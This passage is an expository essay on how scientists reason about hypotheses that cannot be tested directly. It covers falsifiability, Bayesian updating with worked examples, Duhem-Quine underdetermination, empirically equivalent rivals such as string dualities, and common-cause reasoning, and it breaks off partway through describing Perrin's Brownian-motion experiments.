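# Reasoning about hypotheses that cannot be tested directly

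## What it means for a hypothesis to be out of reach of direct testing

Many scientific hypotheses concern things that nobody can observe, such as particles too small to see, events that took place before there was anyone to record them, and parts of the universe so distant that their light will never reach us. Since no one can settle such hypotheses by looking, philosophers of science have long argued about what else could count for or against them. The most pessimistic answer is that nobody could ever be justified in believing claims about unobservable things. Dana Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025), calls this the bleak view and rejects it. Many others reject it too, but they disagree about which considerations can justify such beliefs.

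### Hypotheses, predictions and tests

A hypothesis is a claim about the world that someone puts forward without yet knowing whether it is true. A prediction is a claim about something observable that follows from the hypothesis. It can concern the past as well as the future, so a claim about what a fossil bed will turn out to contain is a prediction. Evidence is any observation that bears on the hypothesis, whether or not anyone predicted it.

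Almost no hypothesis yields a prediction by itself. One example is the hypothesis that physical space obeys Euclid's geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, whereas on the surface of a sphere they add up to more. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss allegedly tried to test this hypothesis by measuring a triangle between three mountaintops. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, such a measurement supports Euclid only if undisturbed light travels along Euclidean straight lines. That is an auxiliary assumption, a background claim needed to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. In the early twentieth century, Henri Poincaré pointed out that a result of exactly 180 degrees would also fit a spherical space in which some force bends the light.

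A direct test of a hypothesis is an observation for which the hypothesis, combined with accepted background assumptions, predicts a different outcome than its rivals do. The assumptions must be accepted because people could derive a prediction from almost any hypothesis if they could choose whatever auxiliary assumptions they liked. The philosopher Elliott Sober has proposed a comparative criterion of testability along these lines. In *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, Sebastian Lutz (2011) objects that Sober's restrictions on auxiliary assumptions are partly redundant, partly unjustified and, above all, too weak.

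### Four ways to be out of reach

A hypothesis can lack a direct test for quite different reasons.

1. A test is possible but not yet practical. Example: whether light consists of particles or waves, as the question stood in 1700.
2. The thing is unobservable but has observable effects. Example: an electron, which leaves a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber.
3. The thing lies in the past, or in a region from which no signal can arrive. Example: which molecule first copied itself on the early Earth.
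4. A rival makes all the same predictions. Example: whether the solar system is at rest in Newton's absolute space or drifts through it at constant speed.

The dispute about light shows how an impractical test can become practical. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles, while Hooke and Huygens held that it is a disturbance in a medium called the ether. Both sides could explain refraction. As Tulodziecki recounts, the evidence did not favor either theory until the white spot experiment. In the early nineteenth century, physicists found a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, where the wave theory required one.

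Nobody can observe electrons, but a hypothesis about them may still face a direct test whenever rival accounts imply different tracks. Direct testing fails when the rival accounts imply the same effects, and light is again an example. Bas van Fraassen's *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001) describes a device that the physicist Arthur Zajonc built, in which a lamp and lenses send light into a box without its striking anything. A person who looks in sees only blackness until a lever moves an object into the light and the object shines. People see lit things but never the light itself. Ancient atomists supposed that light consists of small, fast particles. Aristotle supposed that nothing travels, and that light is a state of transparency in the medium between the eye and the object. Observing lit rooms and burning mirrors could not decide between these accounts, because both implied the same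 effects.

We cannot directly test hypotheses about past events or unreachable regions because we are in the wrong time or place. An observer at the right time and place could have tested them directly, but we have to rely on surviving traces or on theories that scientists have tested elsewhere.

Newton's conception of absolute space implies a difference in principle between rest and uniform motion. By his laws, however, as the philosopher Robert DiSalle notes, force, mass and acceleration are the physically meaningful quantities, while velocity is relative. If Newton's mechanics is correct, adding 100 kilometres per second in one direction to the velocity of everything in the universe would not change the reading of any instrument, however well built. Philosophers call hypotheses empirically equivalent when no observation could tell them apart. It is easy to apply the label too soon, because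 two hypotheses may seem equivalent only until someone invents a new instrument or revises an auxiliary assumption.

### Falsifiability

Karl Popper made the best-known attempt to say whether an untestable claim still belongs to science. He held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a contrast between Einstein and Freud impressed him deeply. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends near massive bodies, which was highly improbable under the Newtonian physics of the time. The theory would have been in serious trouble if Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurements had contradicted this prediction. Popper could conceive of no human behaviour, however, that would contradict Freud's psychoanalysis.

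The criterion rests on an asymmetry between proof and refutation. A single white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, but no number of black ravens proves it. Popper knew that practice is messier, since the observer may have made a mistake, and he acknowledged that scientists often keep theories despite conflicting observations. The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1910s and 1920s, had held that a sentence with no verifiable content has no meaning. Popper instead used his criterion to separate science from non-science, and he thought that ideas outside science could still be enlightening.

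The criterion applies to a theory as a whole, so an untestable part doesn't necessarily make the theory unscientific. Astronomers could have refuted Newton's mechanics whenever they measured a planet's position, even though the theory included an untestable claim about absolute rest. A bare claim that something exists can likewise be part of a testable theory. "Somewhere there is an element with atomic number 72" cannot be refuted on its own, because nobody can search everywhere. But Niels Bohr deduced several of the element's properties from his theory of the atom, and chemists used them to find the element, which they named hafnium.

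However, adding any claim to a testable theory produces a combination that is also testable. For example, Newton's laws plus the claim "invisible spirits admire the planets" rule out the same planetary positions as Newton's laws alone. Being part of a scientific theory is therefore not, by itself, evidence for an untestable claim. The claim gains support only if the theory's predictions depend on it, or if it follows from the parts of the theory on which they do depend. Absolute rest meets neither condition, and a physicist can drop it from Newton's mechanics without losing any predictions.

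### How evidence changes a probability

Popper denied that science uses induction, and he distinguished corroboration, the credit a theory earns by surviving risky tests, from probability. Bayesians, who take their name from a theorem in probability theory, measure the support for a hypothesis in probabilities. John D. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, sets out the basic apparatus. The prior probability of a hypothesis H is its probability before one takes the evidence E into account. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior probability, P(H | E), which reads "the probability of H given E":

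P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Write the same equation for not-H, divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

In words, the new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

Suppose a geologist wonders whether a dry valley once held a lake, and gives the idea a prior probability of 0.2. A borehole then brings up a layer of fine clay. The geologist estimates the chance of finding such a layer as 0.9 if there was a lake and 0.3 if there was not, since river floods also leave clay. The prior odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1:4, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3. So the odds become 3:4, and the probability of a lake is 3/7, about 0.43. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 valleys like this one, 20 had a lake, and 18 of those have the clay. Of the 80 that had no lake,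 24 also have it. So 18 of the 42 valleys with clay had a lake.

Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis even slightly more probable. The clay more than doubles the probability of the lake hypothesis and so confirms it, though the hypothesis is still more likely false than true. In ordinary speech "confirmed" often means "established", and mixing up the two meanings causes a good deal of confusion about hidden things. To get from 0.2 to above 0.99, the geologist would need six pieces of evidence as good as the clay, each independent of the others both if there was a lake and if there was not. If two rival hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so no observation can change their relative odds.

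The answer also depends on the prior. After the same borehole, someone who started at 0.5 would end at 0.75, and someone who started at 0.02 would end at about 0.06. Norton distinguishes objective Bayesians, who believe that each state of knowledge has one correct prior, from subjective Bayesians, who let people start from any prior as long as they obey the rules of probability, and hope that enough evidence will lead them to agree. The likelihoods can be just as uncertain. The 0.3 figure is an average over every way clay could have got there without a lake, including ways nobody has thought of.

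Norton thinks probabilities work very well where background facts support them and mislead where none do. His example is Peter van Inwagen's argument about why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argues that only one possible world is empty while infinitely many contain something, so if probability is spread roughly evenly over them, the empty one has a probability of zero. Norton calls this a fallacy because no fact supports the even spread. Geologists can defend a prior by pointing to other valleys they know of. There may be nothing comparable for a hypothesis about a region that no signal can reach, and a precise probability would then imply more knowledge than anyone has.

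### Believing, accepting and pursuing

Two people who assign a hypothesis the same probability can still take different attitudes to it. One may believe it is true, while the other believes only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about what can be observed, past and future, is correct. The second commitment is weaker, because a true theory must be empirically adequate, but an empirically adequate theory can be false about what cannot be observed. A theory is therefore never more likely to be true than to be empirically adequate. Even the weaker commitment is substantial, because it covers every observable event, including those nobody will ever witness.

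For van Fraassen, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work within it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* includes Richard Healey's objection that scientists go on using theories they know to be wrong about some observable phenomena. One reply is that acceptance comes in degrees. Much of what Healey has in mind could also be called pursuit, which means working on a hypothesis because it is promising, without believing it. The geologist who pays for a second borehole at a probability of 0.43 is pursuing the lake hypothesis. At 0.05, drilling might still be worth the money if it were cheap or finding a lake mattered enough.

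Scientific realists hold that well-confirmed theories are approximately true, that the entities they postulate exist, and that we have good reason to believe both. A realist who accepts the physics of electrons therefore believes in electrons. Constructive empiricists, following van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), hold that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, so a physicist can accept the same physics and remain agnostic about whether electrons exist. Tulodziecki points out that both camps think the world exists independently of our minds and that theories should be read literally, so both treat "there are electrons" as either true or false. Reference works differ on whether constructive empiricism rules out justified belief in unobservable things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the view that evidence can never entitle us to such beliefs.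 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a view about the aim of science, which leaves individuals free to believe more than that aim requires. The second reading fits van Fraassen better, since he grants that believing a theory because it best explains the facts is not in itself irrational.

Whether a hypothesis can be tested directly depends on what counts as "observable". Van Fraassen applies the word to whatever humans could perceive unaided in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons qualify, because a traveller could go close enough to see them. Detection by instruments does not count. Van Fraassen argues that when a tree is reflected in water, we can also look at the tree and check how the tree, its reflection and our eyes line up, whereas with a microscope we have the image and can only postulate that it is related to an object in this way.

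On this definition, a dinosaur is observable, and so is a planet in a galaxy whose light will never reach us, although nobody will ever see either. A constructive empiricist who accepts palaeontology therefore believes in dinosaurs on the evidence of bones and footprints, but need not believe in electrons, whose effects physicists can produce at will. Critics find this arbitrary, because people infer mice from the signs that mice leave and could infer electrons from their tracks in the same way. Van Fraassen replied in 1985 that experience is our only legitimate source of information about the world, so what we can experience rightly affects what we believe. He later questioned that premise. Even if it is true, it does not explain why the limits of possible experience should matter so much, since nobody has actually experienced either a living dinosaur or an electron.

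## Logical arguments that evidence cannot settle the choice

If a friend spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, you can rule out six oranges, but you can't tell whether the friend bought one, two or some other number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses this example to introduce underdetermination, which is when the evidence does not settle which of several hypotheses to believe. Looking in the shopping bag would settle the question about the oranges, but some philosophers have argued that no evidence could settle the choice between scientific theories. One argument starts from predictions that fail, and another from rival theories whose predictions all succeed.

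### Testing hypotheses in groups

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist and historian Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics on its own. As with Gauss's triangle, a prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions. If a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A jointly imply an observation that does not occur, then at least one of them is false, but the failed prediction does not show which.

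Duhem's best-known example concerns light. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. In the mid-nineteenth century Foucault built an apparatus to compare the two speeds, and physicists took his result to show that light is faster in air. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Foucault actually saw a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. Physicists needed optical assumptions to infer the speeds from the spots, and further assumptions to conclude that the particle theory was false. Newton's followers had derived their prediction partly from a view about how water and air act on the particles. Duhem thought that physicists could have changed that view and kept the particles, if they had cared enough to try.

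He also denied that refuting the particle theory would have proved the wave theory. If one of two contradictory theorems in geometry is false, the other must be true, but two physical hypotheses rarely exhaust the possibilities. Light might be something else, and twentieth-century physicists later described it in a way that fits neither theory.

Duhem expected the good sense of physicists to decide which assumption to give up, but good sense has a mixed record. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to discover Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they again postulated an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, close to the sun. There was no such planet, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it.

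In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument beyond physics to all beliefs. He compared our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none there can give up the belief, or can decide that they are on a different street, that brick looks different from what they thought, or that they are hallucinating. Quine concluded that people can hold on to any statement "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. He thought some of these changes were more sensible than others. He said people prefer small changes and simple theories, though he regarded these preferences as pragmatic.

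Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replied that a great deal depends on the word "can". People can cling to a belief against overwhelming evidence, but that does not show what it is reasonable to believe. Laudan grants that for any finite body of evidence there are indefinitely many incompatible theories that logically imply it. This shows only that deductive logic cannot single out the true theory, which hardly anyone expected it to do. The radical conclusions need a far stronger premise, that every theory is as well supported by the evidence as any of its rivals, and Laudan finds no argument for that in Quine. Some of Quine's manoeuvres do not even save the belief in question. For example, someone who defends the sentence "there are brick houses on Elm Street" by redefining "Elm Street" to mean Oak Street, where there are brick houses, is no longer making the original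 claim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops Quine's reply to Laudan. Laudan relies on principles of good reasoning to separate sensible revisions from silly ones, but in Quine's picture those principles are also beliefs, and just as open to revision. This is a fair reading of Quine, but the argument applies to beliefs about brick houses as much as to beliefs about electrons, so it gives no special reason to distrust hypotheses about things nobody can see.

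Duhem's own point still stands, but it is weaker than it looks. To predict that sunlight will contain the spectral lines of helium, an astronomer needs assumptions about the optics of cameras and spectrographs as well as the assumption that the sun contains helium. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, observes that the lines are nevertheless strong evidence of helium in the sun and at best tangential evidence about cameras. Assumptions used together can gain very different amounts of support when their prediction succeeds, and can lose very different amounts when it fails. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish the logical form of the problem, which has no solution, from an epistemic form in which scientists have further information that makes one assumption more suspect than another.

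### Assigning blame after a failed prediction

Probabilities make it possible to say how much more suspect one hypothesis is than another. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, worked through a case from astronomy. Over the centuries the moon's motion appears to speed up very slightly. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implied this acceleration, and astronomers celebrated the result as a triumph. Then Adams, in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion* (1853), corrected an oversight in the calculation, and the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers had given the theory great credit for the success but treated the failure as a minor embarrassment, which looks like dogmatism.

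Let T be Newton's theory and A the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation are too small to matter. (If the earth's rotation slows down, the days lengthen, and the moon seems to speed up when astronomers time it by the length of the day.) Dorling guessed that a typical astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and would have treated them as independent. That gives the following figures:

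| Combination | Prior probability | Likelihood of the observed acceleration | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 1/1000 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.100 |

The likelihood in the first row is zero because T and A together imply a different acceleration. If A is false, some poorly understood influence is at work, and Dorling gave it a 1 in 20 chance of producing roughly the right figure. The third row covers rival theories of gravity, which would have to explain the acceleration without such an influence. Most could explain it no better than Newton's theory. Dorling allowed that about one in fifty, weighted by plausibility, might yield an effect of the right general size, and again gave these a 1 in 20 chance of getting the figure right. Each entry in the last column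 is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of the four products.

Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003. The theory loses so little mainly because its rivals predict the observed figure poorly, not because it started out more probable. If the priors are 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the assumption, the theory still falls only to 0.56, and the assumption drops to 0.07. But if the 1/1000 in the third row is changed to 1, so that every rival predicts the observed figure outright, Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to about 0.23 and the auxiliary assumption rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Dorling thinks Marx's theory was in something like this position. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, and most rival theories would have led people to expect the rise that took place.

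The astronomers may therefore have been reasonable, and tidal friction does slow the earth's rotation. But the calculation cannot show that they had the right numbers. Dorling reconstructed the numbers from what scientists wrote at the time, and the "one in fifty" has to cover theories that nobody had yet formulated.

### Rivals that fit the same evidence

The other line of argument needs no failed predictions. Suppose a scientist measures some quantity at three times and gets 0 at time 0, 1 at time 1 and 2 at time 2. The straight line y = x passes through all three points. So does every curve of the form

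y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

whatever number c stands for, because the added term is zero at each of the three times. With c = 1 the curve reaches 9 at time 3, where the line reaches 3. A fourth measurement of 3 would rule out every curve in this family except the line, but it would leave all the curves y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Each new point eliminates infinitely many curves, and infinitely many remain.

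This shows that fit with the data can never be the only reason for preferring one curve to another. Later data can still distinguish between them, however. The line and the curve with c = 1 give different values for time 3, so a scientist can wait and measure. Predicting tomorrow's temperature involves the same difficulty, so the example has more to do with induction in general than with hidden things.

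Rival hypotheses that predict the same result for every possible observation are more troublesome. Ancient astronomers seemed to have such a pair. They believed that the sun moves at a uniform speed, yet in the northern hemisphere winter is six days shorter than summer. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, describes two ways they found to reconcile these. In one, the sun moves on a circle whose centre lies some distance from the earth. In the other, the sun moves on a small circle, which itself travels around a larger circle centred on the earth. Around 200 BC Apollonius of Perge demonstrated that both arrangements fit the record equally well, because the sun's position is the sum of the same two arrows, added in a different order.

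In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen used Newton's absolute space to make the same point about modern science. No instrument could distinguish a universe at rest in absolute space from one moving through it at constant velocity. Newton's mechanics combined with the claim that the universe is at rest therefore has a rival that fits the same observations for every possible speed and direction.

When two theories H₁ and H₂ give all possible evidence the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1, and their posterior odds equal their prior odds for ever:

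P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂)

The evidence may still make both theories more probable. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.3 to Newton's mechanics with a resting universe, 0.1 to the same mechanics with one particular drift, and 0.6 to all other theories. If observations then refute all the others, the first two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The odds between them are still three to one, and those odds came entirely from the prior, so defending them requires something other than the theories' success in predicting observations.

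### Whether every theory has such rivals

A few examples from physics do not show that theories in general have empirically equivalent rivals. André Kukla tried to establish the general claim with recipes for producing a rival to any theory T. One is to assert that T is false but everything it implies about observable things is true. Another is to say that the world behaves as T describes only while someone is observing it. A third is to suppose that powerful beings manipulate our experience so that T appears true.

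The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that these are versions of Descartes' evil demon. If they give us reason to doubt the theory of electrons, they give us the same reason to doubt that there are chairs in the next room. Van Fraassen's recipe avoids this problem because it starts from the content of one theory, but Stanford thinks it fails because it adds an idle claim about absolute velocity to the theory, which a sensible Newtonian can drop. Even a Newtonian who keeps the claim and has the velocity wrong is right about nearly everything else.

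The artificial rivals may also be less credible than the originals. Norton considers a revised geology in which the world began in 4004 BC with its fossils already in place. It has the same observable consequences as ordinary geology, but Norton denies that the fossils support it equally, because nothing about them favors 4004 BC over 8008 BC or last Tuesday.

This is consistent with the result about equal likelihoods, because the revised hypothesis includes more than the original. The bare claim that the world began in 4004 BC gives no reason to expect these particular fossils, so finding them counts heavily against it. Its defender can write the whole fossil record into the hypothesis, and the likelihood then matches that of ordinary geology. But the prior probability of "the world began in 4004 BC with exactly these fossils" is the probability of the first part multiplied by the probability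 of those fossils given the first part, which is tiny. The revision therefore raises the likelihood but lowers the prior. The same applies to the hypothesis about powerful beings, because they could have given us countless other experiences.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin published the most influential attack on this line of argument in 1991. They first argued that empirical equivalence is always relative to the state of science, because instruments and auxiliary assumptions change. For example, the particle and wave theories of light both accounted for all of geometrical optics, and their predictions differed only when physicists took the causes of refraction into account.

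Defenders of underdetermination have two replies. They can apply equivalence to entire systems of belief, which already contain all the auxiliary assumptions. They can also say that a theory's rivals may change over time, as long as there is always at least one when somebody has to decide whether to believe the theory. The second reply would be enough if it were true, but someone would have to show that a new rival is always available. Laudan and Leplin's argument is also limited, because it gives no reason to expect that absolute velocity could be detected while Newton's laws stand.

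Their other argument is that a theory can gain support from evidence it does not predict, and can fail to gain support from evidence it does. For example, the hypothesis that regular reading of scripture causes boys to reach puberty predicts that boys who read scripture will reach puberty. They do, but this is no evidence for the hypothesis, because everyone expects it anyway. Conversely, a theory may follow from a broader theory that other evidence supports.

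Suppose H₁ and H₂ make the same predictions and each has a probability of 0.5. A broader theory G implies both H₁ and an unrelated observation E. Neither H₁ nor H₂ implies anything about E. If H₁ is true, the chance that G is true is 0.5, and if G is false, the chance of observing E is 0.2. Then P(E | H₁) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6, while P(E | H₂) is 0.2. Observing E changes the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 in favour of H₁. Theories with the same logical consequences can thus have different likelihoods, and when they do, the result about permanent odds does not apply.

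The argument no longer applies when the rivals are complete systems of the world, because no theory remains outside them to support either one. But complete rival systems are much harder to construct than variants of one theory, and quickly constructed examples like the drifting universe do little to make it plausible that such rivals exist.

John Earman replied in 1993 that Laudan and Leplin had dismissed the problem too easily. He argued that its seriousness depends on the method of inference, which they had not specified. Using Bayesian methods, he showed that when hypotheses use a richer vocabulary than the evidence does, even unlimited evidence may fail to distinguish between them. The worry is therefore greater for claims about unobservable things than for claims about observable things that nobody happens to have observed. He also gave two real examples: Newtonian gravity, which physicists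 can describe either as a force or as curvature, and the overall shape of the universe beyond what any observer could see. Earman thought a few such examples should make us suspect that only a lack of imagination prevents us from finding more.

Most philosophers of science have not shared the suspicion. The convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics, and it is unclear what they imply about fields like geology or genetics. Philip Kitcher responds by asking for an actual rival and then considering whether it is serious enough to threaten our confidence. This seems right for empirically equivalent rivals, because nobody has shown that most theories have any. It is less comforting about theories that merely fit the evidence so far and that nobody has thought of yet, since no one can produce those on request.

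### One theory in two wordings

Equivalent theories pose a problem only if they really are different. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook would produce a book that contradicts the original sentence by sentence but describes the same world. Norton suspects that many famous pairs of theories are more like this than they seem. Proving that two theories agree about everything observable requires a manageable description of what each implies, and usually only the theory's own structure provides one. A proof short enough for a journal article must then match the two structures. If they match completely, the theories may well be the same. If one theory has extra structure, the other makes the same predictions without it, so the extra structure probably corresponds to nothing in the world.

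Newtonian gravity is a good test case. In the usual version, a falling apple would move in a straight line at constant speed if no force acted on it, and gravity changes that motion. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs showed how to derive the same motions without a gravitational force. In their version spacetime is curved, and the apple follows the straightest path available. Earman counts these as two rival theories. Norton replies that they differ only over the background of unaccelerated paths from which gravity supposedly deflects things, and that physicists now generally regard this background as superfluous.

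Norton's argument makes it likely, but cannot prove, that known pairs are variants of one theory. Lorentz kept believing in a stationary ether long after Einstein had shown how to do without one, and no experiment could have forced him to stop. The argument also does not cover equivalent theories so unlike each other that nobody can prove them equivalent. And, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there is no general guarantee that someone can formulate a theory that keeps only what two rivals share.

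General relativity also has equivalents. *Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle* (Mancini, Tino and Capozziello, 2025) compares it with two theories that attribute gravity to other geometrical features of spacetime. One uses torsion, a kind of twisting, and the other uses nonmetricity, which makes lengths change as one carries them from place to place. All three have the same field equations and the same solutions, so the classic tests of general relativity support the other two equally well. Mancini and colleagues nevertheless consider them distinct theories. General relativity assumes that gravity and inertia are the same thing, so that in a small enough region a suitable frame of reference makes the effects of gravity vanish. The other two theories can recover this last result without assuming it. Mancini and colleagues hope that this will lead to an observable difference, but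 it does not yet, because none of the three theories predicts that the result will fail.

A century ago Hans Reichenbach drew a much more sweeping conclusion, that we can ascribe any geometry to space if we also postulate a "universal force" that distorts all measuring instruments in the same way. On this view, the choice of geometry is a convention. Mulder (2025), in *Conventionalism in general relativity?*, reviews a dispute that began in 2014, when James Weatherall and J. B. Manchak tested the claim mathematically. They asked whether some force field of the ordinary kind could always make up for a change of geometry, so that bodies would move along the same paths as before. It can in Newtonian gravity, but in general relativity they found a class of changes for which no such field exists. These changes multiply all lengths and durations at each point by a common factor that varies from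 point to point.

Patrick Dürr and Yemima Ben-Menahem objected in 2022 that the proof depends on restrictive assumptions, for instance that the two geometries differ only by such a factor. Mulder replies that two claims have been confused. Reichenbach claimed that any geometry can replace any other, and a single class of exceptions refutes that. Comparing more geometries does not remove the exceptions. To keep the claim, a Reichenbachian would have to accept universal effects that do not behave like ordinary forces. The more modest claim, that every geometry has at least one workable alternative, has been neither proved nor refuted for general relativity. Geometry is therefore less a matter of choice than Reichenbach thought, at least for anyone who requires universal effects to behave like ordinary forces, but the proof does not show that the evidence determines a single geometry.

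String theory, in which the basic objects are tiny vibrating strings, contains equivalences between descriptions that look nothing like each other. Dawid and Franzmann (2025) describe several of these "dualities" in *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory*. All are still conjectures, though often with strong circumstantial evidence behind them. One relates a theory in which a dimension is curled up into a circle of radius R to a theory in which the radius is 1/R, measured in units of the string length. A closed string on such a circle has a momentum around it set by a whole number n, and it winds around the circle a whole number w of times. The momentum adds a term n/R to the string's energy, and the winding adds a term wR. With R = 2, n = 1 and w = 3, the terms are 0.5 and 6. With R = 1/2, n = 3 and w = 1, the two terms swap values and nothing else changes. Another duality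 relates a string theory in a space with five large dimensions, counting time, to a theory without strings or gravity on that space's four-dimensional boundary.

Sebastian De Haro and Jeremy Butterfield come close to saying that dual theories differ only in wording, which seems odd when the theories differ on the size or number of dimensions. They identify the theory with what the dual descriptions have in common and treat the rest as features of the presentation. On that view, there is no fact about whether the circle is large or small for evidence to reveal. James Read and Thomas Møller-Nielsen think this is premature. In the cases from earlier physics that they examined, physicists accepted two descriptions as one theory only once they could say what world both described, and nobody can yet do that for strings. Dawid and Franzmann would believe in the theory's full formal structure without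 believing in any one list of what exists. If R is large, strings have definite positions along the circle much as ordinary objects do, but in the dual description they do not. Dawid and Franzmann think that observers like us would be right to speak of a large dimension, as we naturally would, given where we are and what we can measure, but that this would not put the large dimension on an ultimate list of what exists.

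## Traces and independent measurements that agree

A hypothesis about a hidden cause often makes something likely that would otherwise be a strange coincidence. Theories that give every possible observation the same probability are rare outside mathematical physics. Reichenbach analysed reasoning from coincidences to hidden causes in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, quotes his example of both lamps in a room going out at the same moment. We look for a blown fuse rather than suppose that two bulbs happened to burn out together.

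### Coincidences and common causes

Teachers reason this way about plagiarism, an example that the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Elliott Sober have both used. Suppose two students hand in essays with the same error, which turns up in 1 essay in 100. If they wrote separately, the chance that both essays contain it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If both copied one source, the error only has to occur in that source, so the chance is 0.01. The shared error therefore favours copying by 100 to 1.

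That figure assumes that the students copy faithfully. If each has only an 80 percent chance of carrying the error over, the ratio falls to about 65 to 1. It also assumes that students who did not copy made their errors independently. If a confusing lecture led 1 student in 5 to make this mistake, the ratio is only 5 to 1. The shared feature must also be rare, because a correct statement that appears in 99 essays out of 100 favours copying by 1.01 to 1. Finally, the teacher must not have searched through a thousand possible errors for a match, since two honest essays would then have roughly a 10 percent chance of sharing at least one. Even a ratio of 100 to 1 leaves copying improbable if the prior odds were 1 to 1,000.

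Reichenbach's principle is about kinds of event that occur together more often than chance would produce. If A and B are two such kinds and neither causes the other, the principle implies that some earlier event C causes both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains. Once we know whether C happened, learning about A should give us no further information about B.

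Reichenbach imagined a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10 percent of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 when the food is tainted and 0.1 when it isn't, so each is ill on 17 percent of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on 2.9 percent of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3 percent. Under the principle, we can infer a common cause from this excess, but not what happened on a particular night. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.88; otherwise, they fell ill by coincidence.

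The principle has apparent exceptions. Sober pointed out that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen over the centuries, so the two are correlated, although each has its own causes. On the usual analysis, no earlier common cause can explain the correlations between some pairs of quantum particles either. A coincidence is evidence for a common cause, but the strength of that evidence depends on how probable the coincidence would be without one.

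### How physicists counted molecules

At the end of the nineteenth century, many scientists used the atomic hypothesis without believing in atoms. According to *Historic Dispute*, the physicist Ernst Mach warned against attributing reality to entities that nobody had observed. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to base physics on energy instead. The hypothesis also faced empirical difficulties, which van Fraassen describes in *The Perils of Perrin* (2009). The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, predicts that if molecules are hard spheres, warming a gas takes 1.67 times as much heat at constant pressure as at constant volume. Experiments gave a ratio of 1.4. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, thought this discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

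Chemists could work out the relative weights of molecules, for instance that a water molecule weighs nine times as much as a hydrogen molecule. To get the actual weights, they needed Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in 2 grams of hydrogen or 18 grams of water. The French physicist Jean Perrin found a way to measure it with a microscope.

Perrin studied Brownian motion, the ceaseless, irregular jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. In *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (1910), he credits Léon Gouy with ruling out the obvious causes. The jiggling was the same at night in the countryside as by day near a busy street, so traffic was not shaking the liquid. It continued after the liquid had been given plenty of time to settle, and it did not change when Gouy cut the light a thousandfold. Neighbouring grains moved independently, whereas a current would have carried them together.

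Perrin reasoned that if molecules were pushing the grains about, the grains might behave like enormous molecules. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them, and the heavier the molecules, the faster the air thins. A suspension of grains should thin in the same way. Perrin rubbed gamboge, a yellow pigment made from tree sap, under water to make a cloud of tiny spheres, and sorted them by size in a centrifuge. He put a drop in a sealed cell a tenth of a millimetre deep, focused his microscope on one level at a time, and counted the grains he could see through a pinhole, which he needed because the eye can take in only five or six moving grains at a glance.

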